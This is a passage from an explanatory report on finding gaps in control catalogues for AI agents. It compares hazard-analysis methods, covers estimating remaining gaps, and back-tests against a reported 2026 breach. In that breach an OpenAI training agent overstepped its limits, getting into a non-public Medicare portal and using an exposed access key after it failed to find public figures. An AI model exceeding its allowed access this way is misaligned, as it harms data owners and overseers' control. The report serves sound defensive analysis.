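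A crosswalk row with three matched controls doesn't show whether they share a weakness. Stamatelatos and colleagues say fault trees are good at revealing lost backup because they cross the boundaries between systems. A tree crosses the sections of a catalogue in the same way. The analyst follows the loss through every owner's work and can ask whether a single event would defeat any two of the safeguards. At the retailer, the filter and the test of model changes might come from the same supplier. The person who approves large refunds might also be the one assigned to stop the agent.

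Each tree covers only one top event, so the retailer would need another for leaked addresses. The number of trees may stay manageable if the analyst chooses the events well. For the Minuteman missile, engineers drew just three trees, for an accidental launch by the missile's own program, an accidental ignition of the motor and a faulty launch.

Schneider advises having at least two independent safeguards for every important step in an attack. The refund tree can be used to estimate how much each one reduces the risk. If the payment service enforced a daily limit of $5,000 using its own count, and that limit failed one time in ten, the chance of losing more than $10,000 in an attack would fall from 0.02 to 0.002. To reach the 0.0002 of the first calculation, the retailer would need a second safeguard that is just as reliable and fails for different reasons. This could be a stop within 15 minutes,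 triggered by an alert from the bank account instead of the payment service.

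## Which method finds more when they are tried on the same system?

A crosswalk, an STPA and a fault tree would each reveal problems at the retailer that the other two make harder to see. To learn which finds more in practice, people have to apply several methods to the same system and compare the results, because a worked example can't show this. In the small trials that have done so, analysts using STPA found at least as much as analysts using older methods, but missed some hazards that the older methods revealed. None of these trials involved an AI agent or a search for gaps in a control catalogue.

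The trials compare STPA and fault trees with two other methods. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists the parts of a system, asks how each could fail, and works out how that failure would affect the whole system. At the retailer, one entry might be that the email filter stops running, so hidden instructions reach the agent. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team uses guide words such as "no", "more" and "late" to think of ways a part could deviate from what it is supposed to do. For the retailer's refund alerts, the team would ask what happens if an alert is missing, if there are too many, or if one is late.

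### A blind test on a nuclear plant's cooling pump

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for power companies, compared six methods on the digital control systems of nuclear plants after its members complained that their usual methods worked less well on digital equipment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013) is the transcript of the meeting where EPRI described the results to a committee that advises the commission.

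One of EPRI's examples was a pump that injects cooling water into a reactor at high pressure. A steam turbine drives the pump. During a routine test at one plant, the operators pressed the start button and the system shut itself down. They tried two or three times, and it shut down each time.

A closed steam valve was leaking, so the turbine was already turning at about 700 revolutions per minute before anyone pressed the button. The operators didn't know this, because the control room displayed the flow of water but not the speed of the turbine. To protect the turbine from leaks, the software stopped it if it reached 1,000 revolutions per minute without a start signal, which the software only received once the steam valve was 17% open. Because the turbine was already turning, it reached 1,000 before the valve had opened that far, and the software stopped it even though every part had worked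 as designed apart from the leaking valve.

EPRI gave a diagram of the system to two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), John Thomas and Blandine Antoine, without telling them about the event. They applied STPA and within about three days sent back a list of things that could make the system misbehave. The list included a delayed start signal, which the plant had named as the root cause.

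The result is good evidence that skilled analysts can use STPA to find such a fault before it causes trouble, even from a simple diagram, but weaker evidence that they would have done worse with another method. Thomas worked with Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, and later wrote the *STPA Handbook* with her. The two researchers also listed other causes besides the actual one, and EPRI told them to stop once they had found it. Nobody told the committee how many of the other causes were realistic.

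The STPA slides *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* describe the test as a "blind study to test multiple methods". But in EPRI's account to the committee, only the STPA analysts worked without knowing what had happened. Bruce Geddes, who presented the test for EPRI, said that neither FMEA nor a fault tree would have revealed the event, but he didn't describe a blind attempt with either. John Stetkar, a member of the committee, pointed out that designers of emergency diesel generators had been bypassing this kind of protection for 50 years. An engineer with that experience might have found the fault without any formal method.

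Older methods did well on another of EPRI's examples, a plant that needed four water pumps to run at full power. The system had many backups, but a fault tree showed that losing only two communication modules could leave the plant with too few pumps. A HAZOP then found that a single fault in the circuit board connecting the modules could disable both. This had happened at a real plant when someone dropped a screw while technicians were replacing a failed module. The screw shorted the board and disabled the other module. Engineers with about 30 years of experience had left the fault out of their FMEA, although Geddes accepted that they could and should have included it.

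EPRI's team already knew about the event when it tried HAZOP to see whether it would find what the FMEA had missed, so the comparison wasn't blind. When Stetkar noticed that the FMEA table left out valves that open by themselves, Geddes replied that EPRI had developed the examples only far enough to demonstrate the methods. Some of the omissions may therefore be weak evidence against FMEA.

EPRI's team doubted that any single method could be both complete and reasonably quick. It suggested combining methods and did not name a best one. For example, an analyst could use a fault tree to work down from the plant to its equipment, then use STPA to examine the software that controls the equipment. Dennis Bley, another committee member, warned against giving each method to a different group of specialists, because somebody has to understand how the whole system works.

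### Twenty-one students and three systems

The EPRI examples show that a method can find a particular event. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared how much people find with each method in a trial with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, reported in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*. They randomly assigned the students to three groups of seven. Each group used fault trees, FMEA and STPA once each, applying them to three different systems: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and a device that warns pilots of other aircraft. Because every group used every method, a strong group could not skew the results towards just one of them.

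Before each task, the students had two hours of training in the method. They then had up to two hours to write software safety requirements, such as a rule that the doors must stay shut while the train is moving. At the end of each task, the group agreed on a joint list.

| Method | Average share of all requirements reported | Average share of the types of requirement | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
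| Fault tree | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

The groups reported more requirements with STPA than with FMEA (p = 0.021) or fault trees (p = 0.001), where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the methods were equally good. Each method has only three reports, so the published mean, median and standard deviation are enough to work out the individual shares. The lowest share for STPA was about 40% and the highest for FMEA was about 36%, so STPA came first on all three systems.

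The groups found more requirements with STPA than with the other two methods. They also found more per minute, roughly 10% more than with FMEA and 45% more than with fault trees. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner still call STPA less efficient because it took longer. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

The first column of the table has a serious weakness. On each system, the three methods' shares add up to 100%. They would add up to more if two groups had reported the same requirement and the researchers had counted it once in the total. So either no two groups found the same requirement, which is hard to believe, or the researchers counted duplicates separately.

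A method's share of the requirements listed doesn't show how much it adds to the other methods, which matters to anyone choosing between them. Suppose one group lists ten requirements using STPA, another lists six using FMEA and a third lists four using a fault tree. STPA accounts for 50% of the 20 entries however much the lists overlap. If the STPA list contains everything the other groups found, the other two methods added nothing, but if no requirement appears on more than one list, they doubled the number of requirements found.

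The second column doesn't have this problem, but it may favour STPA for another reason. The researchers sorted the requirements into types using a NASA guidebook and a list of control flaws from Leveson's book on the theory behind STPA. One of these types is missing feedback, which people who have just learned STPA have been taught to look for, so they will naturally do well on it.

The researchers also counted requirements without rating their importance, so a group could raise its score by splitting one requirement into three, just as an analyst can raise a crosswalk's coverage by splitting threats. The 21 participants produced only nine joint reports, on which the results depend. The researchers advised caution because the participants were few and inexperienced.

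### Different hazards in the same car

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, examined the overlap between the two methods' findings. They studied a system that warns a driver of an obstacle ahead and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. Sulaman had already analysed it with STPA for an earlier paper. Beer then analysed it with FMEA, using the same documents but without looking at the earlier results. Beer found 21 hazards with FMEA, and Sulaman had found 22 with STPA.

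The two lists had much less in common than those totals suggest. Sulaman and colleagues put the number of shared hazards at 13 and the number found only with STPA at nine. However, two of the STPA hazards were broad enough to match two FMEA hazards each. If each match counts once, their list of matches gives these figures:

| Found with | Hazards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods | 11 | The system that detects obstacles fails |
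| STPA only | 11 | The brake controller sends no signal to brake |
| FMEA only | 8 | The car fails to switch from automatic to manual braking |

Someone who used only FMEA would have missed 11 of the 30 hazards, and someone who used only STPA would have missed eight. Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the two methods give similar results, meaning similar types of hazard. With both methods, for example, most of the hazards involved software or the failure of a component. This corrects the claim that FMEA cannot reveal software problems. But for a company that wants to know what its catalogue leaves out, the individual hazards matter more than the types, and the researchers also point out that the methods complemented each other in finding them.

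Some of the hazards that only one method found received high ratings. Sulaman rated seven of the 11 STPA-only hazards as catastrophic, three as moderate and one as negligible. Beer scored each hazard in the FMEA by multiplying ratings from 1 to 5 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. The failure to switch to manual braking, which the STPA missed, scored 80 out of 125, and no hazard in the FMEA scored higher. These ratings are limited evidence, because each analyst rated his own findings and almost any fault in a braking system can cause a crash.

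The multiplied score can also hide a serious hazard. Beer's FMEA included an attack, also missing from the STPA, in which someone imitates one of the car's sensors. It received the top score for severity but only 15 overall, because Beer considered it very unlikely. An analyst would have to estimate that likelihood much more carefully for an AI agent that reads emails from strangers.

The STPA did give more detail than the FMEA on how a hazard could arise, listing causes such as delayed messages and a controller with an incomplete picture of the situation. That detail would help the retailer choose a control, because it would know that the alert reaches someone who can't stop the agent, not just that the agent isn't stopped.

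The study's main weakness is that only one person used each method. Sulaman was a doctoral student, and Beer was a consultant with about 25 years' experience in software testing. Some hazards may therefore appear on only one list because of what each man knew. Two people using the same method might also have produced lists that differed by a third. The researchers would have needed at least two analysts for each method to separate the effect of the method from that of the person.

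### Who ran the comparisons

Sulaman and colleagues note that most earlier comparisons of STPA with FMEA and similar methods came from people who had helped to develop STPA. In one comparison they describe, Fleming and colleagues applied STPA to a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over the ocean, and identified 19 safety requirements missing from two official documents. But any capable team that reviews an existing analysis may find something new, because it can concentrate on what the first team left out. Measuring how much STPA contributed would require giving another team the same documents and time but a different method.

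The Stuttgart researchers were more independent, though not entirely neutral. They piloted their experiment on three colleagues who already knew STPA, one of whom was developing software for it. The Swedish and Austrian researchers who studied the car had no obvious stake in either method, and STPA had its smallest lead in their comparison. With so few studies, this could easily be a coincidence, but it is still a reason to give less weight to the larger differences until people with no connection to STPA have reproduced them.

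A trial can be accurate even if the people running it prefer one method. People who know a method well also apply it better, so a trial by its developers may show what experts can achieve with it. A company whose staff learn STPA in an afternoon should expect results closer to the students'.

### Do catalogues help people without security training?

A control catalogue can also help with analysis, because someone looking for threats can read through it for ideas. De Gramatica, Labunets and colleagues (2015), in *The role of catalogues of threats and security controls*, tested this with people who work in air traffic management. Those without security expertise assessed risks with a catalogue, while security experts used the same method without one. The non-experts identified threats and controls that were as good as the experts'.

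This is encouraging for a retailer whose operations staff understand refunds but have never worked in security. However, the two groups differed in expertise as well as in whether they had a catalogue, so the result doesn't show how well the non-experts would have done without one, or how much better the experts would have done with one. Participants without a catalogue found the method easier to use, but they were also the experts.

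A catalogue written for a particular field may work no better than a general one. Labunets, Paci and Massacci (2015), in *Which Security Catalogue Is Better for Novices?*, gave 18 master's students either a general catalogue or a field-specific one. The students rated the field-specific catalogue as more useful and easier to use, but their results with it were no better. With 18 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Still, it suggests that a company should not take its staff's preference for an agent-specific list as evidence that they find more threats with it.

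*A controlled experiment on component fault trees* reports a similar result. Eighteen people from industry and universities worked on aviation problems using ordinary fault trees and a newer version that follows a system's components. The number of correct solutions did not differ significantly between the two.

These findings concern how well people do with a list in front of them. To find gaps, people must also notice what the list omits, and the experiments with shortened fault trees suggest that many would not. A catalogue could therefore improve a beginner's analysis of known threats while drawing attention away from a problem that no entry mentions, such as the retailer's double payment. De Gramatica and colleagues' comparison doesn't settle this, because a team can identify good threats and still miss an important one. In a later paper that drew on 20 interviews and on experiments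 with experts and novices, Labunets, Massacci and colleagues wrote that there was still no evidence-based theory of how effective security catalogues are.

### What an analysis costs

The time needed for an STPA depends mostly on the size of the system and how far the analysts take the work.

| Analysis | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Students in Stuttgart | Seven people for about two hours, after two hours of training | 44% of the requirements reported with all three methods |
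| MIT researchers for EPRI | Two people for about three days | A list that included the cause of a real shutdown |
| Google's pilot | Two engineers, part-time for five months | Defects linked to at least four major incidents |

The MIT figure is for a partial analysis. In its worked example, EPRI identified four commands but examined only one in detail, the command to open the turbine's main control valve further. EPRI estimated that completing every method on every example would have made its report 500 or 600 pages long.

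Much of that bulk comes from combinations of conditions. For the valve command, EPRI's analysts considered five conditions, such as turbine speed and water flow, each with two or three possible states. That makes 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 108 combinations, and someone has to decide whether the command would be dangerous in each. Stetkar doubted that people would still be paying attention after the first few dozen. Thomas replied that analysts can usually merge most of the combinations, and that these came down to about seven. For instance, if the flow is already too high, the valve's position may not matter.

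The retailer's tables would be much smaller. For the command that stops the agent, the retailer's analyst might consider whether the refunds are wrongful, whether a payment is in progress and whether the agent has marked the email as settled. These three yes-or-no conditions give eight combinations, including the double payment.

The most relevant figures for a company come from Google's pilot, which Mylius takes from a 2021 account by Falzone and Thomas. If the two engineers spent half their time on it, the pilot took about five person-months. At an assumed $15,000 per person-month, it cost $75,000, which is less than the refund agent could lose in four hours. A system as small as the retailer's should need far less work than one of Google's.

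The benefit is harder to judge than the effort, because Google linked the defects to the incidents in hindsight. Engineers who know about an incident can easily recognise its cause in a list of defects, but beforehand they would have had to pick out that defect and persuade someone to pay for the repair. Two engineers who spent five months building fault trees or reading old incident reports might also have found some of the defects.

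The trials also gave different results on whether STPA takes longer than the alternatives. The students took 23% longer with STPA than with FMEA. Sulaman and colleagues estimated afterwards that their two analyses had taken about the same time, but they hadn't kept precise records. For a company, the difference between methods probably matters less than how much of the system it chooses to analyse.

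### From brakes and pumps to AI agents

The systems in these trials were all small enough for a few people to understand in a few hours or days. That could make STPA look better or worse than it would on a larger system. Its supporters expect the greatest benefit where many people and machines affect one another, and a simple braking system offers few chances to show this. But a larger system would produce many more commands and combinations, and tired analysts might overlook the important ones.

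The car study also involved very little human activity, and neither analyst found a hazard caused by human error. Most of the retailer's gaps concern people, such as the security analyst who has nobody to call and the operations manager who restarts the agent too early. The car study is therefore almost no help in judging which method is best at finding a safeguard that several owners share.

A crosswalk is the quickest way to check a control catalogue, so the retailer would most like to know how many more gaps its analyst would find by spending another week on STPA or a fault tree. None of these trials measured this, because they compared the more demanding methods only with one another, not with a crosswalk.

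Research on AI agents has not filled these gaps. Mylius demonstrated STPA on a research agent but did not have a second team analyse the same agent with another method. Carlucci and colleagues applied STECA, STPA and FRAM to the same coding agent, but they used each for a different purpose, so their results can't show which finds more. Tetteh and colleagues measured how closely language models agreed when drafting an STPA. This is useful for judging consistency, but models that agree can all miss the same hazard.

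## How should a check be run, and when is it finished?

Each method finds gaps that the others tend to miss, so the retailer should use several of them on the same catalogue. It should open the published lists late, because people who start from somebody else's list tend to think within it, as they did with the shortened fault trees. A sensible order is:

1. List the losses and the hazards that lead to them, and note which versions of the model, tools and catalogue the check covers.
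2. Work out which commands could cause each hazard, as in STPA, and turn the results into constraints.
3. For each constraint, find the control that enforces it as written, the owner and the time limit. Write "nobody" or "none" where the catalogue doesn't supply one.
4. Draw a small fault tree for each serious loss and look for a single event that would defeat two safeguards.
5. Make a crosswalk to an outside list and look for threats that the first four steps missed.
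6. Write clauses to close the gaps, then put each clause through steps 2 to 4.

None of the side-by-side trials tested such a sequence, so the case for it rests on what each step can reveal.

If the crosswalk reveals a loss that the STPA missed, the analyst has to return to the start of the STPA. For example, the retailer's STPA listed two losses, both concerning refunds. AIUC-1's requirement on leaks of personal data (A006) fits neither, so the analyst has to add a third loss and look for hazards that lead to it.

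New clauses also need checking. The retailer first considered limiting refunds to $5,000 a day, but if nobody reacted, the agent could pay out $5,000 on each of ten days. The limit works better if the total resets only after a person has checked the refunds.

### The finished record

| Gap | New clause | Owner | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small refunds have no overall limit | The payment service holds all further refunds once $5,000 has gone out since the last human check | Platform team maintains the limit; finance checks refunds and resets the count | Hold at once; check within four hours |
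| A run of refunds raises no alert | The bank feed alerts security to more than 20 refunds in an hour | Security | Five minutes from the start of the run |
| Security has nobody to call | Security phones the person on duty in operations, then the deputy. Operations keeps one of them on duty at all hours | Security and operations | Five minutes from the alert |
| Stopping the agent has no deadline | The person on duty decides and stops the agent | Operations | Five minutes from the call |
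| Queued orders go out after a stop | A stop also makes the payment service hold unpaid orders | Platform team | At once |
| A restart can cause a double payment | Operations compares open emails with payments and finds the cause of the stop | Operations | Before any restart |
| A failed model test has no consequence | Procurement sets a pass mark and blocks any version below it | Procurement | Before use |
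| Replies can contain another customer's data | The agent can open only the record of the customer it is answering | Platform team | Always |
| Nobody tries to recover the money | Finance asks for wrongful refunds back | Finance | One working day |
| Limits and alerts loosen over time | Every exception has an end date, and security reviews all exceptions together | Security | Every quarter |

The three five-minute limits add up to the 15 minutes in which the retailer must stop the agent. If the agent makes wrongful refunds too slowly to trigger the alert, the $5,000 limit still catches them.

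Finance can read a random sample of refunds, rather than all of them, before it resets the count. A sample of 20 would almost certainly expose an agent that refunds everybody. But if only 5% of the refunds were wrongful, the sample would contain none of them about a third of the time.

The limit uses the payment service's own count and the alert uses the bank feed, so both still work if the log stops. However, the limit and the hold on queued orders both depend on the payment service. If the retailer accepts this weakness, the record should name the person who made that decision.

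### Two independent reviewers

The record contains only the gaps that somebody found. To estimate how many remain, the retailer can have two people check the original catalogue separately. Suppose reviewer A finds 12 gaps, reviewer B finds 10, and six are on both lists, so together they have found 16. B found half of A's gaps, which suggests that B finds about half of all gaps:

estimated total = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

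About four gaps would then remain. Biologists developed this calculation, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They mark the animals they catch on one day and see how many of the next day's catch have marks.

The estimate is sensitive to which gaps count as the same. If the reviewers decide that one of the six shared gaps is really two different ones, the estimated total rises to 12 × 10 ÷ 5 = 24. They would then have found 17, leaving an estimated seven instead of four.

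Shared blind spots are a bigger problem. If both reviewers assume that stopping the agent also stops its queued orders, neither will list the gap, and it won't affect the calculation. El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, measured the effect by simulating inspections of a document with 30 defects. In one case, each reviewer had a 45% chance of finding each of 20 easy defects and a 5% chance of finding each of ten hard ones. The typical estimate was 20, which in effect left out the hard defects. When all 30 were easy, the typical estimate was 29.

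They used a version of the formula that the statistician Chapman devised for small samples:

estimated total = (12 + 1) × (10 + 1) ÷ (6 + 1) − 1 = 19.4

Unlike the simple formula, it still gives a result when the two lists have nothing in common, but that result can be far too low. If each reviewer finds three of 30 defects, with no overlap, the estimate is 4 × 4 ÷ 1 − 1 = 15.

Results from real inspections are less encouraging. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) tested the formulas on data from NASA software professionals who had inspected requirements documents for defects. The researchers knew how many defects each document contained and compared this number with the estimates from every possible combination of reviewers. Most estimates were too low, and no formula was accurate enough with fewer than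 four reviewers. With four or five, the typical error of the best formulas was between 5% and 16%.

One of those formulas, the jackknife, allows for some defects being harder to find than others. With four reviewers, its simplest form takes the number of gaps found and adds three quarters of the number that only one reviewer found. If the reviewers found 22 gaps, and eight of these were each found by only one reviewer, the estimated total would be 22 + 6 = 28.

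El Emam and Laitenberger still consider Chapman's formula a reasonable choice for two reviewers, because they judge it by whether it leads to the right decision about whether to inspect again. Using the formula usually led to better decisions than never inspecting again, but those decisions were often right less than 70% of the time. The retailer should therefore treat "about four remain" as a minimum. It has good reason to look again if the estimate is high, but a low estimate is weak evidence that the catalogue is nearly complete.

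The two reviewers also need to look for the same kinds of gap. In the study of the car's braking system, the STPA and FMEA lists had 11 hazards in common, which gives an estimated total of 22 × 19 ÷ 11 = 38 and suggests that both analyses missed eight. But the analysts may have found different hazards because they used different methods, which would reduce the overlap and make the estimate too high.

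Little is known about how well capture-recapture estimates work in everyday use. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004), in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, found that most studies recommended the jackknife estimator but that the field had little experience of applying it or similar methods. The studies also looked at software documents, where a defect is easier to define than a gap in a control catalogue.

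### Removing controls on purpose

The retailer can also test its reviewers with gaps it has made itself. It takes a copy of the revised catalogue, removes five safeguards and gives the copy to people who haven't seen the original. If they notice four of the five removals, they appear to find 80% of gaps. If they also find 12 real gaps, the estimated total of real gaps is 12 ÷ 0.8 = 15, so about three are still to be found.

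Briand and colleagues trace this method, called seeding, to a 1972 report by Mills of IBM, who proposed adding artificial defects to software before testing it. They say the main objection is that artificial defects tend to be much easier to find than real ones. In the example, if reviewers find only half of the real gaps for this reason, the total is 24 and 12 remain.

The objection applies to catalogues too. A reviewer will quickly notice that a catalogue has no control on logging, but most of the retailer's real gaps lie between controls. A harder and fairer test would remove the deputy from the duty rota, the deadline for the phone call, or the words that make the payment service hold unpaid orders. Each removal also has to open a real gap. If another clause still prevents the loss, reviewers are right not to report the removal.

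Five removals are too few to measure the reviewers' success rate precisely. If they notice four of the five, their true rate could be from about 28% to nearly 100%. The range narrows to between 56% and 94% if they notice 16 out of 20. A small catalogue may not have 20 safeguards to remove at once, but the retailer could spread the removals over several copies and reviewers.

### A back-test on the Medicare breach

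Real incidents can reveal hazards that nobody at the retailer has imagined, which neither estimate does. To find them, the analyst needs to ask which clause, if fully met, would have prevented or limited each incident.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was training and evaluating an internal model that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the model's task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in part of Australia. When it had trouble finding the figures, it got into a non-public part of the portal and looked at internal files. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records.

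The dates come from documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026):

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia notices the email | 84 |
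| 19 September | The news reaches the Prime Minister's office | 92 |

Prevention and notification need separate tests, because a clause can succeed at one and do nothing for the other.

| Clause, fully met | Effect on the breach | Effect on notification |
|---|---|---|
| The company logs everything the agent does | None | None by itself |
| Agents in training visit only approved websites | Perhaps none | None |
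| Agents in training have no live internet access | Prevents it | No breach to report |
| Software stops an agent when it first tries to get past an access control | Probably prevents it | No breach to report |
| Staff investigate any such attempt within 24 hours | None, unless they act within the hour | OpenAI could send its notice in June |
| The company notifies the victim within 24 hours of documenting a breach | None | Notice on 13 August, four weeks earlier |

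OpenAI must have had usable records, since it found the breach by reviewing past activity. But it began that review only after another incident in July, so the records were no help in June. A list of approved websites might also have failed, because the portal publishes the kind of statistics the model needed and could well have been on the list.

Stopping the agent at its first attempt looks more promising. According to Information Age, the agent had tried and failed to reach non-public data at another Australian health agency before it turned to the Medicare portal. A clause requiring it to stop there would have worked only if the software recognised the first attempt, which isn't always easy. For example, OpenAI's agents also used an exposed access key at a Victorian health agency, and it is unclear whether that information was meant to be accessible.

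Gibson reports that OpenAI has since added network restrictions, wider monitoring and controls that block live internet access. Blocking access is the most reliable of these, but it interferes with the training, which was meant to teach the model to find public information.

Much of the criticism concerned OpenAI's slow notification, but OpenAI may have taken longer to find the breach than to report it. Up to 54 of the 83 days passed before OpenAI documented the breach, and at least 29 passed afterwards. Even with a perfect notification clause, Services Australia would have been unaware of the breach for up to 55 days, though it could have fixed the weakness four weeks sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without the email.

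Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had waited to understand more of the facts, and that it now thinks giving partial information is better. The emails support this change, because after waiting a month OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its public statement on 28 September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. A notification clause should therefore require an early notice and a correction whenever the facts change.

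It should also specify who receives the notice. OpenAI wrote to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where the email went unnoticed for about 36 hours. *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* quotes Kwon's explanation that staff saw a technical situation and wanted to contact "the technical counterparties". A rule could require the sender to phone if nobody acknowledges the notice within a few hours. The receiver needs a rule as well, since the news took another eight days to get from the agency's security staff to the Prime Minister's office.

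The back-test reveals a gap at the retailer, where none of the ten new clauses covers an agent that can't open a record and tries to get around the restriction. An eleventh could require the platform team to make the agent pause automatically after such an attempt, and to find out why it tried before letting it continue. The back-test can't show whether OpenAI had a gap in its catalogue or its staff broke a rule, because OpenAI's internal rules aren't public.

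A clause written after an incident will pass a test on that incident. To test the clause fairly, the retailer should finalise the wording and then apply it to incidents that the people who wrote it haven't studied. Many such incidents may soon be available, since OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations of security incidents involving its agents.

### What software can verify

In a machine-readable catalogue, each control has separate fields for the risks it addresses, its owner and its time limit. Software can then list within seconds every risk without a control and every control without an owner, and repeat the search after each edit.

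The retailer's original catalogue would have passed both searches. A search for missing time limits would have been more useful because it would have found C4, which names a person who can stop the agent but sets no deadline. Software can also add up the three five-minute limits and confirm that the total doesn't exceed 15 minutes, but it can't determine whether 15 minutes is short enough or whether security will really make the call.

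*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) describes a partly automated way to assess controls. An assessor scores each control from 0 to 3 on evidence such as configuration files and scan results. Fixed rules then turn the scores into a rating of how feasible each known attack technique remains. The researchers proved that the rules give a valid rating for every possible set of scores, and that strengthening a control never raises an attack's feasibility rating.

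The method was tested on five open-source AI projects. In one project, raising a group of controls to the top score increased the number of attack techniques with the lowest feasibility rating from two to nine. The worst ratings didn't improve, because the controls that mattered most for those techniques were still missing. A company can use this information to decide what to fix next.

But people decide which controls count against which technique, and the proof assumes those decisions are correct. The second guarantee also suits attacks better than hazards. At the retailer, a quick stop in the middle of a payment caused the double payment, so strengthening a control can create a new way to lose money.

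Language models can read the wording of a control, which simple searches can't, but there is little direct evidence of how well they find gaps in control catalogues. OpenAI uses its models to help search about 50 petabytes of data for past incidents, which costs more than $500,000 a day. Models can therefore help with far more material than people could read, but a list of the incidents they found doesn't show how many they missed.

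Seeding would be a good way to measure this. The retailer could give a model 100 copies of its catalogue, each with a different safeguard missing, and count the removals it finds and the false gaps it reports. Capture-recapture is less suitable, because two models trained on similar text probably miss the same gaps. Its estimate of the total number of gaps would then be too low, and the agreement between the models would make that estimate look reliable.

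### When to stop and when to repeat the check

The number of remaining gaps is a poor basis for deciding when to stop, because four missing rules about $50 double payments matter less than one missing limit on refunds. The retailer can reasonably treat the check as finished when:

- every constraint has a clause, an owner and a time limit, or a named person has accepted the risk in writing;
- no single event is enough to cause a serious loss, apart from those that somebody has accepted in the same way;
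- the last crosswalk and back-test added no new hazard;
- a new reviewer finds only gaps that the retailer can afford to leave open for now.

If the new reviewer finds a serious gap, another week of work is easy to justify. That week costs about $3,500 at the $15,000 per person-month assumed for Google's pilot, and the refund agent could lose the same amount in 11 minutes.

A finished check applies only to the system as it was at the time. One of the hazards that Carlucci and colleagues list is that safeguards no longer match what the deployed model can do or how independently it works. Their constraint is that the safeguards must match at all times, so a check on a fixed date each year isn't enough. Most changes require only part of the work:

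| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model | The loss scenarios for every command the agent gives, the alert thresholds and the tests in C8 |
| New tool | The control structure, the commands that use the tool and the fault trees |
| New owner or reorganisation | Every row with that owner, and a rehearsal of the phone call |
| New edition of a standard | The crosswalk for changed requirements and any that rely on them |
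| More refunds or a raised limit | The time limits and the largest possible loss |
| Incident or near miss, at the retailer or elsewhere | A back-test |

These partial checks are quicker if the record shows why each clause exists. OpenSSF recommends tying each threat to a factor, such as a capability or a location, so that an organisation can drop the matching control when the factor disappears. The same link helps find gaps when a factor is added. If the retailer lets the agent issue store credit as well as refunds, a search for every clause that depends on "the agent pays through the payment service" would show that the $5,000 limit doesn't cover the credit.
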